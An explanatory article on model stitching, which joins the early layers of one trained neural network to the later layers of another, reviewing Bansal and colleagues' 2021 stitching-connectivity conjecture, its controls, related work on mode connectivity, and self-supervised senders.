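# Stitching connectivity and the claim that all successful neural networks learn similar representations

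## The question, and how two networks are stitched together

Model stitching compares the internal representations of two trained neural networks. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through one small trainable layer, then measures how well the combined network performs a task. If it performs about as well as the originals, the first network's early layers compute something that the second network's later layers can use. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (2015).

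Six years later, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to ask more broadly whether networks that perform a task well all do it in roughly the same way inside. For the image classifiers they tried, their answer was close to yes. Early layers from one network worked in another even when the two had different initial random weights or training objectives, and early layers from a better network improved a weaker one. How much such a success proves is in dispute, and much of the disagreement is about how the joining layer gets its weights and what else would have passed the same test.

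### Layers, representations and training

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input are its activations. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues studied stitching in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), at the same time as Bansal and colleagues but independently of them. They split a network into two parts at a chosen layer. The first part turns the input into activations, and the second turns those activations into the answer. The activations at the split are the network's representation of the input at that depth.

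A convolutional network, for years the usual kind for images, represents an image as a coarse grid with a short list of numbers at each position. Each number in the list belongs to a channel, which responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a curve, wherever it occurs in the image. A vision transformer, the main alternative, cuts the image into patches and keeps one list of numbers, called a token, for each patch.

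Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, estimates each step from a small batch of examples. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs with different seeds end with different weights even when everything else is equal. In supervised training, each image has a label, and the loss measures errors in predicting it. Self-supervised training computes the loss from unlabelled images; one common version trains the network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image. After self-supervised training, Bansal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of the network's layers, so only this last layer depended on labels.

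Much of this work uses two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck; 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories, according to *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023). For most experiments, Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These are residual networks with 18 and 50 layers respectively, which means they are convolutional networks built from blocks that each add their output to their input.

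### Snowflakes and Anna Karenina

The loss in ordinary training depends only on a network's final outputs, so it doesn't directly constrain the layers in between. A large network can also fit the training data with a vast number of different weight settings. Two networks could therefore reach the same accuracy with internals that have little in common. Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities.

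In the snowflakes scenario, successful networks with different seeds, architectures or objectives learn incompatible internal representations. Even two runs of the same recipe may be incompatible. In the Anna Karenina scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. The name comes from the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, about how happy families are all alike. If this scenario holds, all good vision networks contain something like curve detectors, for example, and better networks have better curve detectors.

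Bansal and colleagues drew two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario. The first, "all roads lead to Rome", is that early layers from one successful network should work inside another with little loss of performance, however differently the two were trained. The second, "more is better", is that a network with more training data, more training time or greater size should have a better version of the same representation, so putting its early layers into a weaker network should improve the weaker one. The second prediction could fail more easily, because a stronger network might have learned different kinds of features that the weaker network's later layers couldn't use, and the swap would then make the weaker network worse.

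Both predictions follow from the Anna Karenina scenario, but a successful swap supports that scenario only to the extent that the swap would have failed if the networks were snowflakes. That depends on how much the joining layer can do by itself.

### The procedure

The sender is the network that supplies the early layers, and the receiver is the one that supplies the later layers. These terms come from *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023); Bansal and colleagues call the two the bottom and top networks.

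1. Freeze both trained networks. From here on no weight in either of them changes.
2. Choose a depth ℓ. Keep the sender's layers up to ℓ and the receiver's layers after ℓ, and discard the rest. In residual networks Bansal and colleagues cut only between blocks, never inside one.
3. Insert a stitching layer at the cut. For convolutional networks it consists of a batch normalisation, a 1×1 convolution and a second batch normalisation. For their transformer it is a single 768×768 matrix, which multiplies every token separately.
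4. Train the stitching layer, and nothing else, on the training images and labels of the task.
5. Measure the error of the whole stitched network on test images, and compare it with the receiver's own test error. Then repeat for the other depths.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) describes a 1×1 convolution as a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) applied identically at every position of the grid. It can mix, drop and rescale channels, but it cannot move information from one part of the image to another. The first stage of the ResNet-18 used here has 64 channels, so a 1×1 convolution between two representations of that width has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Batch normalisation brings each channel to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. This is also affine once training is over, so it adds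 no expressive power. Bansal and colleagues included it only because it makes the layer easier to train.

A 1×1 convolution also merges into the neighbouring convolution, because two consecutive linear maps are equivalent to one. If the two original networks have the same architecture, the stitched network therefore has that architecture too, with effectively no extra layer.

### A two-unit example

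A stitching layer is needed because two networks can learn the same features but order and scale them differently. Suppose that at some depth the receiver has just two units, with activations (a₁, a₂), and its later layers compute a₁ − a₂ and answer "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The sender might have learned the same two features in the opposite order and with a₂ doubled, so that it supplies (2a₂, a₁).

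Take a picture of a cat for which a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. The receiver by itself computes 3 − 1 = 2 and answers "cat". With the sender plugged straight in, the later layers get (2, 3), compute −1 and answer "dog". For a picture of a dog with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2 the error goes the other way: the later layers get (4, 1), compute 3 and answer "cat". The combination is wrong both times, although the sender has everything the receiver needs. One 2×2 matrix repairs it exactly, for these pictures and all others:

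$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2a_2 \\ a_1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a_1 \\ a_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can expect real networks to differ in this way, because training doesn't tie a given feature to a given position in the list, and shuffling a layer's units together with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But if both of the sender's units had carried the sum a₁ + a₂, no matrix could have recovered the difference a₁ − a₂, and the stitch would have failed because the sender lacked information the receiver needed.

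Lenc and Vedaldi observed the first kind of failure when they joined the early layers of one ImageNet network to the later layers of another, AlexNet, with no conversion in between. The combined network misclassified more than 99% of the validation images, about the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. AlexNet itself misclassified 43%. With a trained stitching layer, the combined network's error was 43% for a cut after the first convolutional layer and 50% for a cut after the fifth.

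### The stitching penalty

Write A for the receiver, $A_{>\ell}$ for its layers after depth ℓ, and r for the representation that the sender supplies. (In the abstract of their paper Bansal and colleagues use the letters the other way round.) Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the family of stitching layers that the experimenter allows, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on the task. The lowest loss that any allowed stitch can reach is

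$$L^{*}_{\ell} = \inf\big\{\, \mathcal{L}(F_s) \;:\; s \in \mathcal{S} \,\big\}, \qquad \text{where } F_s(x) = A_{>\ell}\big(s(r(x))\big)$$

Here $F_s$ is the stitched network: an image x passes first through the sender's layers, then through the stitching layer s, then through the rest of the receiver. The infimum is the lowest value that the loss reaches or approaches as s ranges over the whole family. Subtracting the receiver's own loss gives the stitching penalty:

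$$\text{penalty} = L^{*}_{\ell} - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

When the loss is test error, the penalty is measured in percentage points. If the receiver misclassifies 5% of test images and the stitched network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 points. If the stitched network misclassifies only 4%, the penalty is −1 point, which means the sender's layers improved on the ones they replaced.

Bansal and colleagues get the sign of the penalty wrong in one place. They write that r is at least as good as the receiver's first ℓ layers if the penalty is "non-negative", and the version published at the NeurIPS conference has the same wording. By their own formula, the penalty has to be non-positive, meaning zero or below. Their appendix correctly counts an improvement as a negative penalty. The slip may have happened because the same passage gives test accuracy as an example of $\mathcal{L}$, and accuracy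 goes up when error goes down.

The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ determines when two representations count as the same. If the family contained only permutations, the penalty would ignore only the order of the units, and the doubled feature in the example above would still count as a difference. With 1×1 convolutions, the penalty ignores any linear remixing of channels, but not a scrambling of positions within the image.

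### Two ways to train the stitching layer

No one can search the whole family $\mathcal{S}$, so in practice an experimenter trains one stitching layer and hopes that it comes close to the best. Bansal and colleagues used task-loss matching, which adjusts the layer so that the stitched network gets the labels right:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(A_{>\ell}(s(r(x))),\, y\big)\big]$$

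Here x is an image, y is its label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The error signal passes backwards through the receiver's frozen layers to the stitching layer, the only layer whose weights can change. Csiszárik and colleagues used a variant that replaced the labels with the receiver's own outputs, and found that the choice hardly affected their results.

Direct matching leaves the task out. It fits the stitching layer so that its output comes as close as possible to the activations that the receiver's own early layers, $A_{\le\ell}$, would have produced for the same image:

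$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\|s(r(x)) - A_{\le\ell}(x)\|^2\big]$$

For a linear stitch, this is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution and needs no labels or gradual training. Each image contributes one equation per grid position, so few images are needed. Balogh and Jelasity computed their direct matches from 100 images.

In the two-unit example, direct matching has only one perfect solution, the matrix that restores (a₁, a₂), while task-loss matching has many. One of these is a matrix that turns the sender's output into (a₁ − a₂, 0). It would give the right answer on every picture because the receiver's later layers use only the difference, but the receiver's own early layers would hardly ever produce such a pair. Balogh and Jelasity argue that training does produce stitches of this kind, which reach high accuracy with activations unlike the receiver's own.

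Direct matching has the opposite weakness. It treats all errors of a given size alike, including errors in directions that strongly affect the receiver's later layers. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the methods in 2021 on pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. On ResNet-20, a small residual network for CIFAR-10, task-loss matching almost fully preserved the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

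Training by gradient descent can also fail to find a good stitch. Csiszárik and colleagues trained the same stitch 50 times from random starting points and 50 times from the least-squares solution. Most runs ended at similar accuracy, but some got stuck at poor solutions, while starting from least squares gave consistently good results. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists the training step as a source of instability in stitching scores, in addition to the computation it requires. A high measured penalty may therefore mean that the representations are incompatible, or that a good stitch exists but training did not find it.

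This problem occurs in practice with larger models. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on stitching large vision transformers trained on different data with different objectives. In one pair, the sender was DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and the receiver was SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. Both have 24 layers, and the task was fMoW, a dataset of satellite images. For a cut after layer 2, task-loss matching gave an accuracy of 25.1%. Mai and colleagues then trained the stitching layer first to reproduce the receiver's final-layer activations and only afterwards to solve the task, which raised accuracy at the same cut to 51.7%. The frozen networks and the type of stitching layer were the same in both cases, so at least half of the attainable accuracy had been missing for reasons unrelated to compatibility.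 Mai and colleagues attribute this to the long stretch of frozen layers that the error signal has to cross before it reaches the stitch. For a cut after layer 22, the gap was small, with 68.6% for task-loss matching and 71.8% for the two-stage method.

Mai and colleagues also used a more powerful stitch than the 2021 work did, a small two-layer nonlinear network instead of a linear map. The more a stitching layer can do by itself, the less we can infer from its success about the networks on either side.

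### The controls of 2021

Bansal and colleagues knew that a sufficiently flexible stitching layer could learn to turn any representation into any other, in which case a low penalty would not be evidence of similarity. As their main check, they stitched a ResNet-18 with random weights to a trained receiver on CIFAR-10, and they ran the same kind of control on ImageNet. The penalty was high at late layers. This shows that the stitching layer cannot replace many trained layers, so its flexibility does not explain a low penalty between two trained networks at those depths.

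The untrained sender did nearly as well as a trained one at early layers. Bansal and colleagues took this to mean that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones, and noted that centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares the geometry of two sets of activations, follows the same trend. Hernandez and colleagues repeated the control with 16 small residual networks of ten to eighteen layers. Stitches involving an untrained network had low accuracy at most pairs of layers, and the exceptions were pairs where both networks were cut near the start. Hernandez and colleagues think a stitching layer can easily undo the effect of a few random layers, which gives the receiver usable input.

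That explanation is plausible, but depth also matters because an early cut leaves the receiver with most of its trained layers, which can do most of the task if the information in the image has survived. Either way, success at an early layer is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, because an untrained network also succeeds there. The difference in penalty between a trained and an untrained sender at the same depth is more informative than the penalty alone. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes using stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure unwanted learning by the stitch. The poor optimisation that Mai and colleagues found is unlikely to explain the high penalties at late layers, where the error signal passes through only a few frozen layers. But an untrained network is only one kind of uninformative sender,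 and Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, have since stitched even clustered random noise into trained classifiers.

Bansal and colleagues also varied the size of the stitching layer. A convolution with a larger kernel takes input from a neighbourhood of grid positions instead of one, and a 9×9 kernel has 81 times as many weights as a 1×1 kernel. They tried kernels of width 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 between two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, and the test error of the stitched network barely changed, so their results do not depend on the choice of 1×1. However, both networks were trained and the smallest stitch already worked well, which left little room for larger ones to improve. The check does not show how far a 9×9 kernel could make up for an untrained sender, which is more relevant to the suspicion that the stitching layer learns the task.

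Bansal and colleagues also tested a joining step with far more freedom. They froze the early layers of a ResNet-164, reset all the layers above the cut to random weights and retrained them on the task. Researchers have often used this form of fine-tuning to judge the quality of a representation, but it did not distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one, because the retrained upper layers could reach good accuracy on top of either. The linear probe, a single linear classifier on a layer's activations, is at the other extreme. Early layers score poorly on it regardless of their quality because the classes are not yet linearly separable there. Stitching sits between the two because it keeps the receiver's powerful later layers but does not let them adapt.

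In most of the 2021 comparisons, both networks and the stitching layer trained on images from the same dataset. The exceptions include the vision transformers of Bansal and colleagues, which trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. Csiszárik and colleagues also joined networks trained on ImageNet and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. A further control is needed when the models were trained on other data, because the stitching layer may raise accuracy merely by adapting a general-purpose model to a new task. Mai and colleagues controlled for this with self-stitching, in which they put an identical trainable layer at the same depth into the sender alone and into the receiver alone, and trained it on the same data. The stitched pairs beat both baselines at every depth tested, so the extra layer alone does not account for the gains.

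## Stitching connectivity between networks trained from different random seeds

The least demanding test of the Anna Karenina scenario uses two networks that share an architecture, dataset and training recipe and differ only in their random seed. If even their internal representations were incompatible, there would be little point in asking about networks with different objectives or sizes. Bansal and colleagues stitched such pairs at many depths and found a low penalty at every depth they tried. They called this property stitching connectivity and conjectured that it is nearly universal.

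### A sequence of stitched networks

Take two trained networks A and B with L layers each. For every i from 0 to L, let $S_i$ be the network that runs B's first i layers, then a stitching layer $s_i$, then A's remaining layers:

$$S_i(x) = A_{>i}\big(s_i(B_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

A is the receiver throughout, and B is the sender. $S_0$ is A and $S_L$ is B. Each $S_i$ in between uses one more layer from B than the previous network and needs its own separately trained stitching layer.

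In a plain convolutional network, the stitching layer merges into the neighbouring convolution, so every $S_i$ has the same architecture as A and B. Bansal and colleagues claim this for convolutional networks in general, but it is not quite true of residual networks. A residual block adds its input to its output through a skip connection, and most skip connections have no weights that could absorb the stitch. The same is true of the blocks of a vision transformer. In these cases the stitched network has one more small linear map than the originals, so strictly speaking its architecture is different, though this hardly matters for the error rates.

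A and B are stitching-connected if every $S_i$ has a test loss comparable to A's. The definition covers only joins between layers at the same depth, although later experiments have also joined layers at different depths.

Here is an invented example with five layers. The numbers are test errors in per cent.

| | $S_0$ = A | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_3$ | $S_4$ | $S_5$ = B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
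| First pair | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Second pair | 6.0 | 6.3 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

The original networks are equally accurate in both pairs, so their accuracy doesn't predict the difference in stitching penalty. In the first pair the penalty never exceeds 1.1 points, and most people would call the pair stitching-connected. In the second pair it reaches 25 points at $S_3$. Either A's last two layers cannot use what B's first three compute, or training failed to find the right stitch.

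The second pair still does well at $S_1$ and $S_4$, as almost any two good networks would. At $S_1$, even an untrained sender usually does well. At $S_4$, only A's final linear classifier remains. Suppose this classifier multiplies the last activations by a matrix $W_A$ with one row per class, and B's classifier uses $W_B$. If the rows of $W_A$ are linearly independent, there is a stitch M with $W_A M = W_B$, and the stitch's constant term can correct for any difference in the classifiers' constants. The stitched network can then reproduce B's answers exactly, however little A and B have in common. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the middle of the sequence.

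### The conjecture

Bansal and colleagues informally conjecture that, for natural architectures and data distributions, two networks of the same architecture will be stitching-connected if they are trained by stochastic gradient descent with independent seeds and independent training sets from the same distribution. They also state a stronger version, that almost all the minima stochastic gradient descent reaches for a fixed data distribution are stitching-connected to each other. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change would reduce the loss further.

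"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" supports the conjecture with experiments but doesn't prove it. The conjecture would be hard to prove or refute as stated, because it doesn't define which architectures count as natural or how small a penalty must be to count as low. A penalty of 3 percentage points means 60% more mistakes for a receiver that misclassifies 5% of images, but 12% more for one that misclassifies 25%. A testable version would have to specify a penalty threshold and the share of seed pairs that must stay below it.

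### Six pairs on CIFAR-10

The main experiment stitched together two networks trained from different initialisations for each of six architectures. Three were versions of ResNet-18 with 32, 64 and 128 filters in the first layer. The others were ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network called Myrtle-CNN, and a vision transformer with twelve blocks. At every depth tested, the stitched network's test error stayed close to that of the original networks. Bansal and colleagues report that stitching added at most 3% to the error, which we take to mean percentage points.

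The transformer experiment was slightly different because both networks were trained on the synthetic images of CIFAR-5m, while the stitching layer was trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The layer could therefore adapt to real photographs, which the receiver had not been trained on, and this may explain some of the low penalty.

Two networks trained on the same images might also resemble each other just because both have fitted the same examples. The conjecture rules this out by requiring independent training sets, but the main experiment varied only the initialisation. Bansal and colleagues report a similar result for networks with disjoint training sets, but only in one sentence and without figures. That result deserves more space, since it comes from the version of the experiment that matches the conjecture.

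Six pairs are also very few for a claim about almost all minima. If one pair in three failed in general, six random pairs would still all succeed about 9% of the time, since (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09. And with only one pair per architecture, the experiment cannot show how much the penalty varies between pairs of seeds. The result is more convincing because the architectures are so different from each other and a second group independently found much the same thing.

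### Ten runs per architecture

Csiszárik and colleagues measured relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy as a share of the receiver's, and averaged it over ten runs for each of three convolutional networks. They trained Tiny-10 (a simple ten-layer network) and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on CelebA, where the task is to predict 40 attributes of a face.

The baseline connected the sender to the receiver with no conversion. The average cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, was 4.69 for ResNet-20 and 6.99 for Tiny-10. A network that gave every class the same probability would score 2.30 (the natural logarithm of ten), so the unconverted combinations did worse than uninformed guessing.

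Task-loss matching nearly preserved the accuracy of ResNet-20 and caused no collapse in accuracy at any layer of Tiny-10. Direct matching was weaker overall but worked at almost every layer of Tiny-10. Csiszárik and colleagues also restricted the direct match to rotations and reflections, which cannot stretch the set of activations. At later layers, this did as well as an unrestricted linear map, so much of the difference between networks trained from two seeds seems to be a change of axes at those layers.

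They repeated the experiments with and without batch normalisation, and with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, another common training method. They found no unmatchable pair. Relative accuracy was lowest after the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, at 80%. Without a threshold, it is unclear whether this counts as success. At 80% relative accuracy, a receiver with 90% accuracy would fall to 72%. This 18-point penalty is six times the largest that Bansal and colleagues report.

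The worst case came oddly early in the network, where even an untrained sender normally does well. Training may have failed to find a better stitch.

In a separate experiment, they varied the width of ResNet-20 and started each stitch from the least-squares solution. Relative accuracy was already very high at the standard width and rose further as the networks got wider. This could mean that wider networks learn more similar representations. But doubling the number of channels on both sides also gives the stitching layer four times as many weights, and a wider sender has more spare channels from which to construct the receiver's input. Separating these explanations would require also stitching untrained senders at each width and checking whether they improve by the same amount.

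### Earlier findings about single neurons

Results from before 2021 were more mixed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks and tried to match their neurons, one by one or in groups. They found that some features appeared reliably in several networks while others did not. Groups of neurons in different networks spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces, so they could express the same combinations of features, but the individual neurons divided each subspace differently. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) looked for groups of neurons that span the same subspace in two networks, and concluded that the same layers of networks from different initialisations are less similar than people had generally expected.

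Much of the conflict with the 2021 results comes from different standards of similarity. A linear stitch can undo any change of axes within a subspace, so it can work despite the differences between individual neurons that Li and colleagues saw. It can also discard features that the receiver's later layers ignore, whereas a comparison of subspaces gives those features full weight. Two networks can therefore differ in many features and still stitch well, as long as the sender has the features the receiver uses.

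Csiszárik and colleagues tested how far the match can be reduced to pairs of neurons. They trained the stitching matrix with a penalty that pushed its entries towards zero, so that each of the receiver's channels would draw on only a few of the sender's. When 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, direct matching lost much of its accuracy, but task-loss matching still found a workable stitch. They concluded that neurons in two networks typically don't pair off one to one, and that a good match needs mixtures of them. This fits the earlier findings quite well. The 2021 studies also showed that a mixture is enough to keep the receiver working.

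### Low-loss paths between networks

An older, related line of research concerns the networks' weights. A network's weights are a list of numbers, so each trained network is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. As Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, two groups found in 2018 that a curve of nearly constant loss often connects the minima that training reaches. This is called mode connectivity, where "mode" means a minimum.

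Linear mode connectivity is a stricter property, which requires the straight line to work. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the two networks and Err is the test error, then

$$\mathrm{Err}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) \approx \mathrm{Err}(\theta_A) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Independently trained networks usually fail this test, partly because their neurons can be in different orders. The two-unit cat-and-dog network from the previous section subtracts its second activation from its first, so its final weights are (1, −1). An equivalent network has the two units in the opposite order and final weights (−1, 1). Both networks classify every picture correctly, but halfway between them the final weights are (0, 0), so the output is zero for every picture. If we first reorder one network's units to match the other's, the two networks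 become identical, and the network halfway between them also classifies every picture correctly.

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to obtain pairs that pass. The first is to train one network briefly, copy it, and continue training the copies on different random batches. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the shared training lasted 5 of 160 epochs (passes through the training data). The second is to train two networks independently and then reorder the neurons of one to match the other. The Git Re-Basin algorithm does this, but ResNet-20 had to be made 32 times wider to remove the rise in error along the line between the two networks, and the algorithm did not work for VGG-16, another standard convolutional network.

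In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that all minima found by stochastic gradient descent are linearly connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. This resembles the stitching conjecture, but neither implies the other. The stitching sequence moves between networks in discrete steps. Even after each stitch is folded into the layer after it, $S_i$ and $S_{i+1}$ differ in the weights of two whole layers, and the loss may be high between them.

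Two networks can be stitching-connected even when the loss is high on the straight line between their weights. Consider a network with two layers and one weight in each, which has to output its input unchanged. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both solve the task, since each pair multiplies to 1. Their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies the input by about 3. If the second solution is (1,000, 0.001) instead, the midpoint multiplies the input by about 250. Zhao and colleagues prove that in any network whose last two layers allow this kind of rescaling, the loss on a straight line between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily high. The solutions in both examples are still perfectly stitching-connected, because a stitching layer only has to divide the activations by 10 or by 1,000.

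Real networks also seem easier to stitch than to average. ResNet-20 came close to full accuracy when stitched at its standard width, whereas averaging weights after reordering the neurons needed 32 times that width to succeed. The comparison is inexact because the wide version also used a different kind of normalisation. We would still expect stitching to be easier, because a reordering is one very special kind of linear map.

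Conversely, a curved low-loss path between two networks gives little information about what happens when the early layers of one are joined to the later layers of the other, though a straight path may give more. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks not connected by a straight low-loss path relied on different attributes of the input or, for language models, generalised in different ways.

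### Linear paths inside each layer

Zhou and colleagues looked at what happens to the activations along a straight path. Let $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ be the activations at layer ℓ of the network with weights θ. They found that, in nearly all layers,

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) \;\propto\; \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

Mixing the weights of the two networks has about the same effect as mixing their activations, apart from an overall scale. This property, called layerwise linear feature connectivity, appeared in every tested setting where linear mode connectivity held.

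It is the stronger of the two properties, at least when both networks are accurate. If it holds at the output layer, the mixed network can be wrong only on images that at least one of the originals gets wrong. So if each original misclassifies at most 5% of the images, the mixed network misclassifies at most 10%.

Zhou and colleagues prove that two conditions together produce the effect. The first concerns the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Applying it to a mixture of the two networks' activations has to give the same result as mixing afterwards, which is the case if each unit has the same sign in both networks. The second, which they call commutativity, comes close to stitching. If H stands for the activations that enter a layer and W for that layer's weights, it requires

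$$W_A H_A + W_B H_B = W_A H_B + W_B H_A$$

The two networks can swap activations at this layer without changing the sum of the results, but that alone does not make them stitchable. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are equal, the swap preserves the sum for any activations, including ones that later layers could not use.

Zhou and colleagues tested stitching separately, without a stitching layer. They connected the early layers of one network directly to the receiving network, using only pairs that started from a common copy. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a small fully connected network had an error of 1.8%, and the stitched versions had at most 2.7%. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the receiving network's error was 7.1% and the worst stitched version's was 11.8%. For ResNet-20, the figures were 8.6% and 13.4%.

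Zhou and colleagues describe the stitched errors as close to the originals. That description is generous for VGG-16 and ResNet-20, where stitching raised the error by almost 5 points, although joining independently trained networks without conversion gives far worse results. The experiment provides little evidence about the stitching conjecture, because the copies had a common starting point and the conjecture is about independent runs.

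### What the theory explains

Zhao and colleagues study connectivity through symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same. They prove that in a linear network, which has no nonlinear step such as ReLU between layers, the perfect solutions form $2^{l-1}$ separate connected pieces if the network has l layers and square, invertible weight matrices. For example, with two layers and one weight per layer, the solutions of $w_2 w_1 = 1$ form the two branches of a hyperbola, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. If each layer has at least two neurons, reordering them can move any solution onto the same piece as any other, so that a path of perfect solutions connects the two.

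The linear case does not explain stitching connectivity, which is trivial there. If the first i layers of network B amount to an invertible matrix, a stitch can undo that matrix and apply network A's instead, with zero penalty. This works for any pair of perfect solutions, so it doesn't depend on how the networks were trained. The argument fails with ReLU between the layers, because one network may zero out information that the other needs.

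For nonlinear networks the theorems are narrower. Zhao and colleagues mention a 2023 proof that wide two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are linearly connected with high probability, and another result that wider networks are better connected. The second fits what Csiszárik and colleagues saw when they widened ResNet-20. But these theorems are about paths through the space of weights, so applying them to stitched networks would require a further argument. Zhao and colleagues describe extending their own results to nonlinear networks as a challenge for future work, in part because no one knows the full set of symmetries for many architectures.

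### Does connectivity reveal a bias of stochastic gradient descent?

Bansal and colleagues thought the most interesting consequence concerned training. The many weight settings that fit the training data could in principle classify images in quite different ways, for instance by memorising the training set. They argue that if the solutions found by training nearly all stitch to each other, then stochastic gradient descent must favour solutions with essentially the same internal representations. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because the loss function does not explicitly reward it.

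This argument has a gap, because connectivity is evidence of a bias only if other, equally accurate solutions would fail to stitch. Bansal and colleagues say that two networks with very different internals would fail, but the sender with high penalties in their different-seed experiment was an untrained network, which is not a solution. Nearly every accurate network of a given architecture might stitch successfully, including ones that this training method would never find.

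It is also unclear whether stochastic gradient descent is the cause. Csiszárik and colleagues found no unmatchable pairs with Adam either, so the cause may be something both methods share, such as the architecture, the data or the small random initial weights. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that some other optimisers reach less connected minima, but that evidence concerns paths between weights rather than stitching. A better test would be to deliberately build a network that matches an ordinary one's test accuracy while relying on different information in the images, and then check whether the two can still be stitched.

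## Stitching networks trained with different objectives, labels or architectures

Networks that differ only in their random seed have the same training objective, so it is not very surprising if they can be stitched together. The Anna Karenina scenario also covers networks with different objectives, labels or architectures. Bansal and colleagues tested changes of objective and labels but did much less on architecture, where most of the evidence comes from other groups.

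### Three ways to learn without labels

The self-supervised networks in the 2021 experiments were trained with SimCLR, SwAV or DINO. All three methods reward a network for producing similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, such as cropped, recoloured or blurred versions. A network could do this by giving every image the same output, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent that.

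SimCLR, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares each copy with every other copy in the batch. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the outputs for copies i and j of the same image, and let τ be a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss for copy i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all other copies in the batch, so the loss is low only if copy i is closer to its partner than to copies of other images. For example, a batch of two images has four copies. With τ = 0.5, if copy i has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to both copies of the other image, its loss is about 0.34. If the network gives every image the same output, the loss rises to log 3, about 1.10.

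SwAV, from Caron and colleagues, uses clusters instead of direct comparisons between images. The network learns reference vectors called prototypes, assigns each copy of an image to them, and is trained to predict one copy's assignment from the other copy. The assignments must spread evenly over the prototypes within a batch, so the network cannot put every image in the same cluster.

DINO, also from Caron and colleagues, trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that sees a different crop of the image. The teacher has the same architecture, and its weights are a running average of the student's past weights. To prevent the trivial solution, one adjustment to the teacher's output stops any single unit from dominating, and another stops the output from becoming uniform.

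None of these losses uses the 1,000 ImageNet categories, but the methods' goals overlap with those of supervised training. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so two crops of a photograph often share that object and little else. Supervised training also commonly uses random crops, so it too trains a network to ignore the framing. This overlap may partly explain any similarity between the two kinds of network.

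### Self-supervised senders in a supervised receiver

For the ImageNet experiment, Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-50s that other groups had trained and released. They used one sender per self-supervised method and a supervised network as the receiver. The standalone accuracies were within one percentage point of 75%, except for SimCLR at 68.8%. Every sender could be stitched into the receiver at all depths tested, with a penalty of up to about 5 percentage points.

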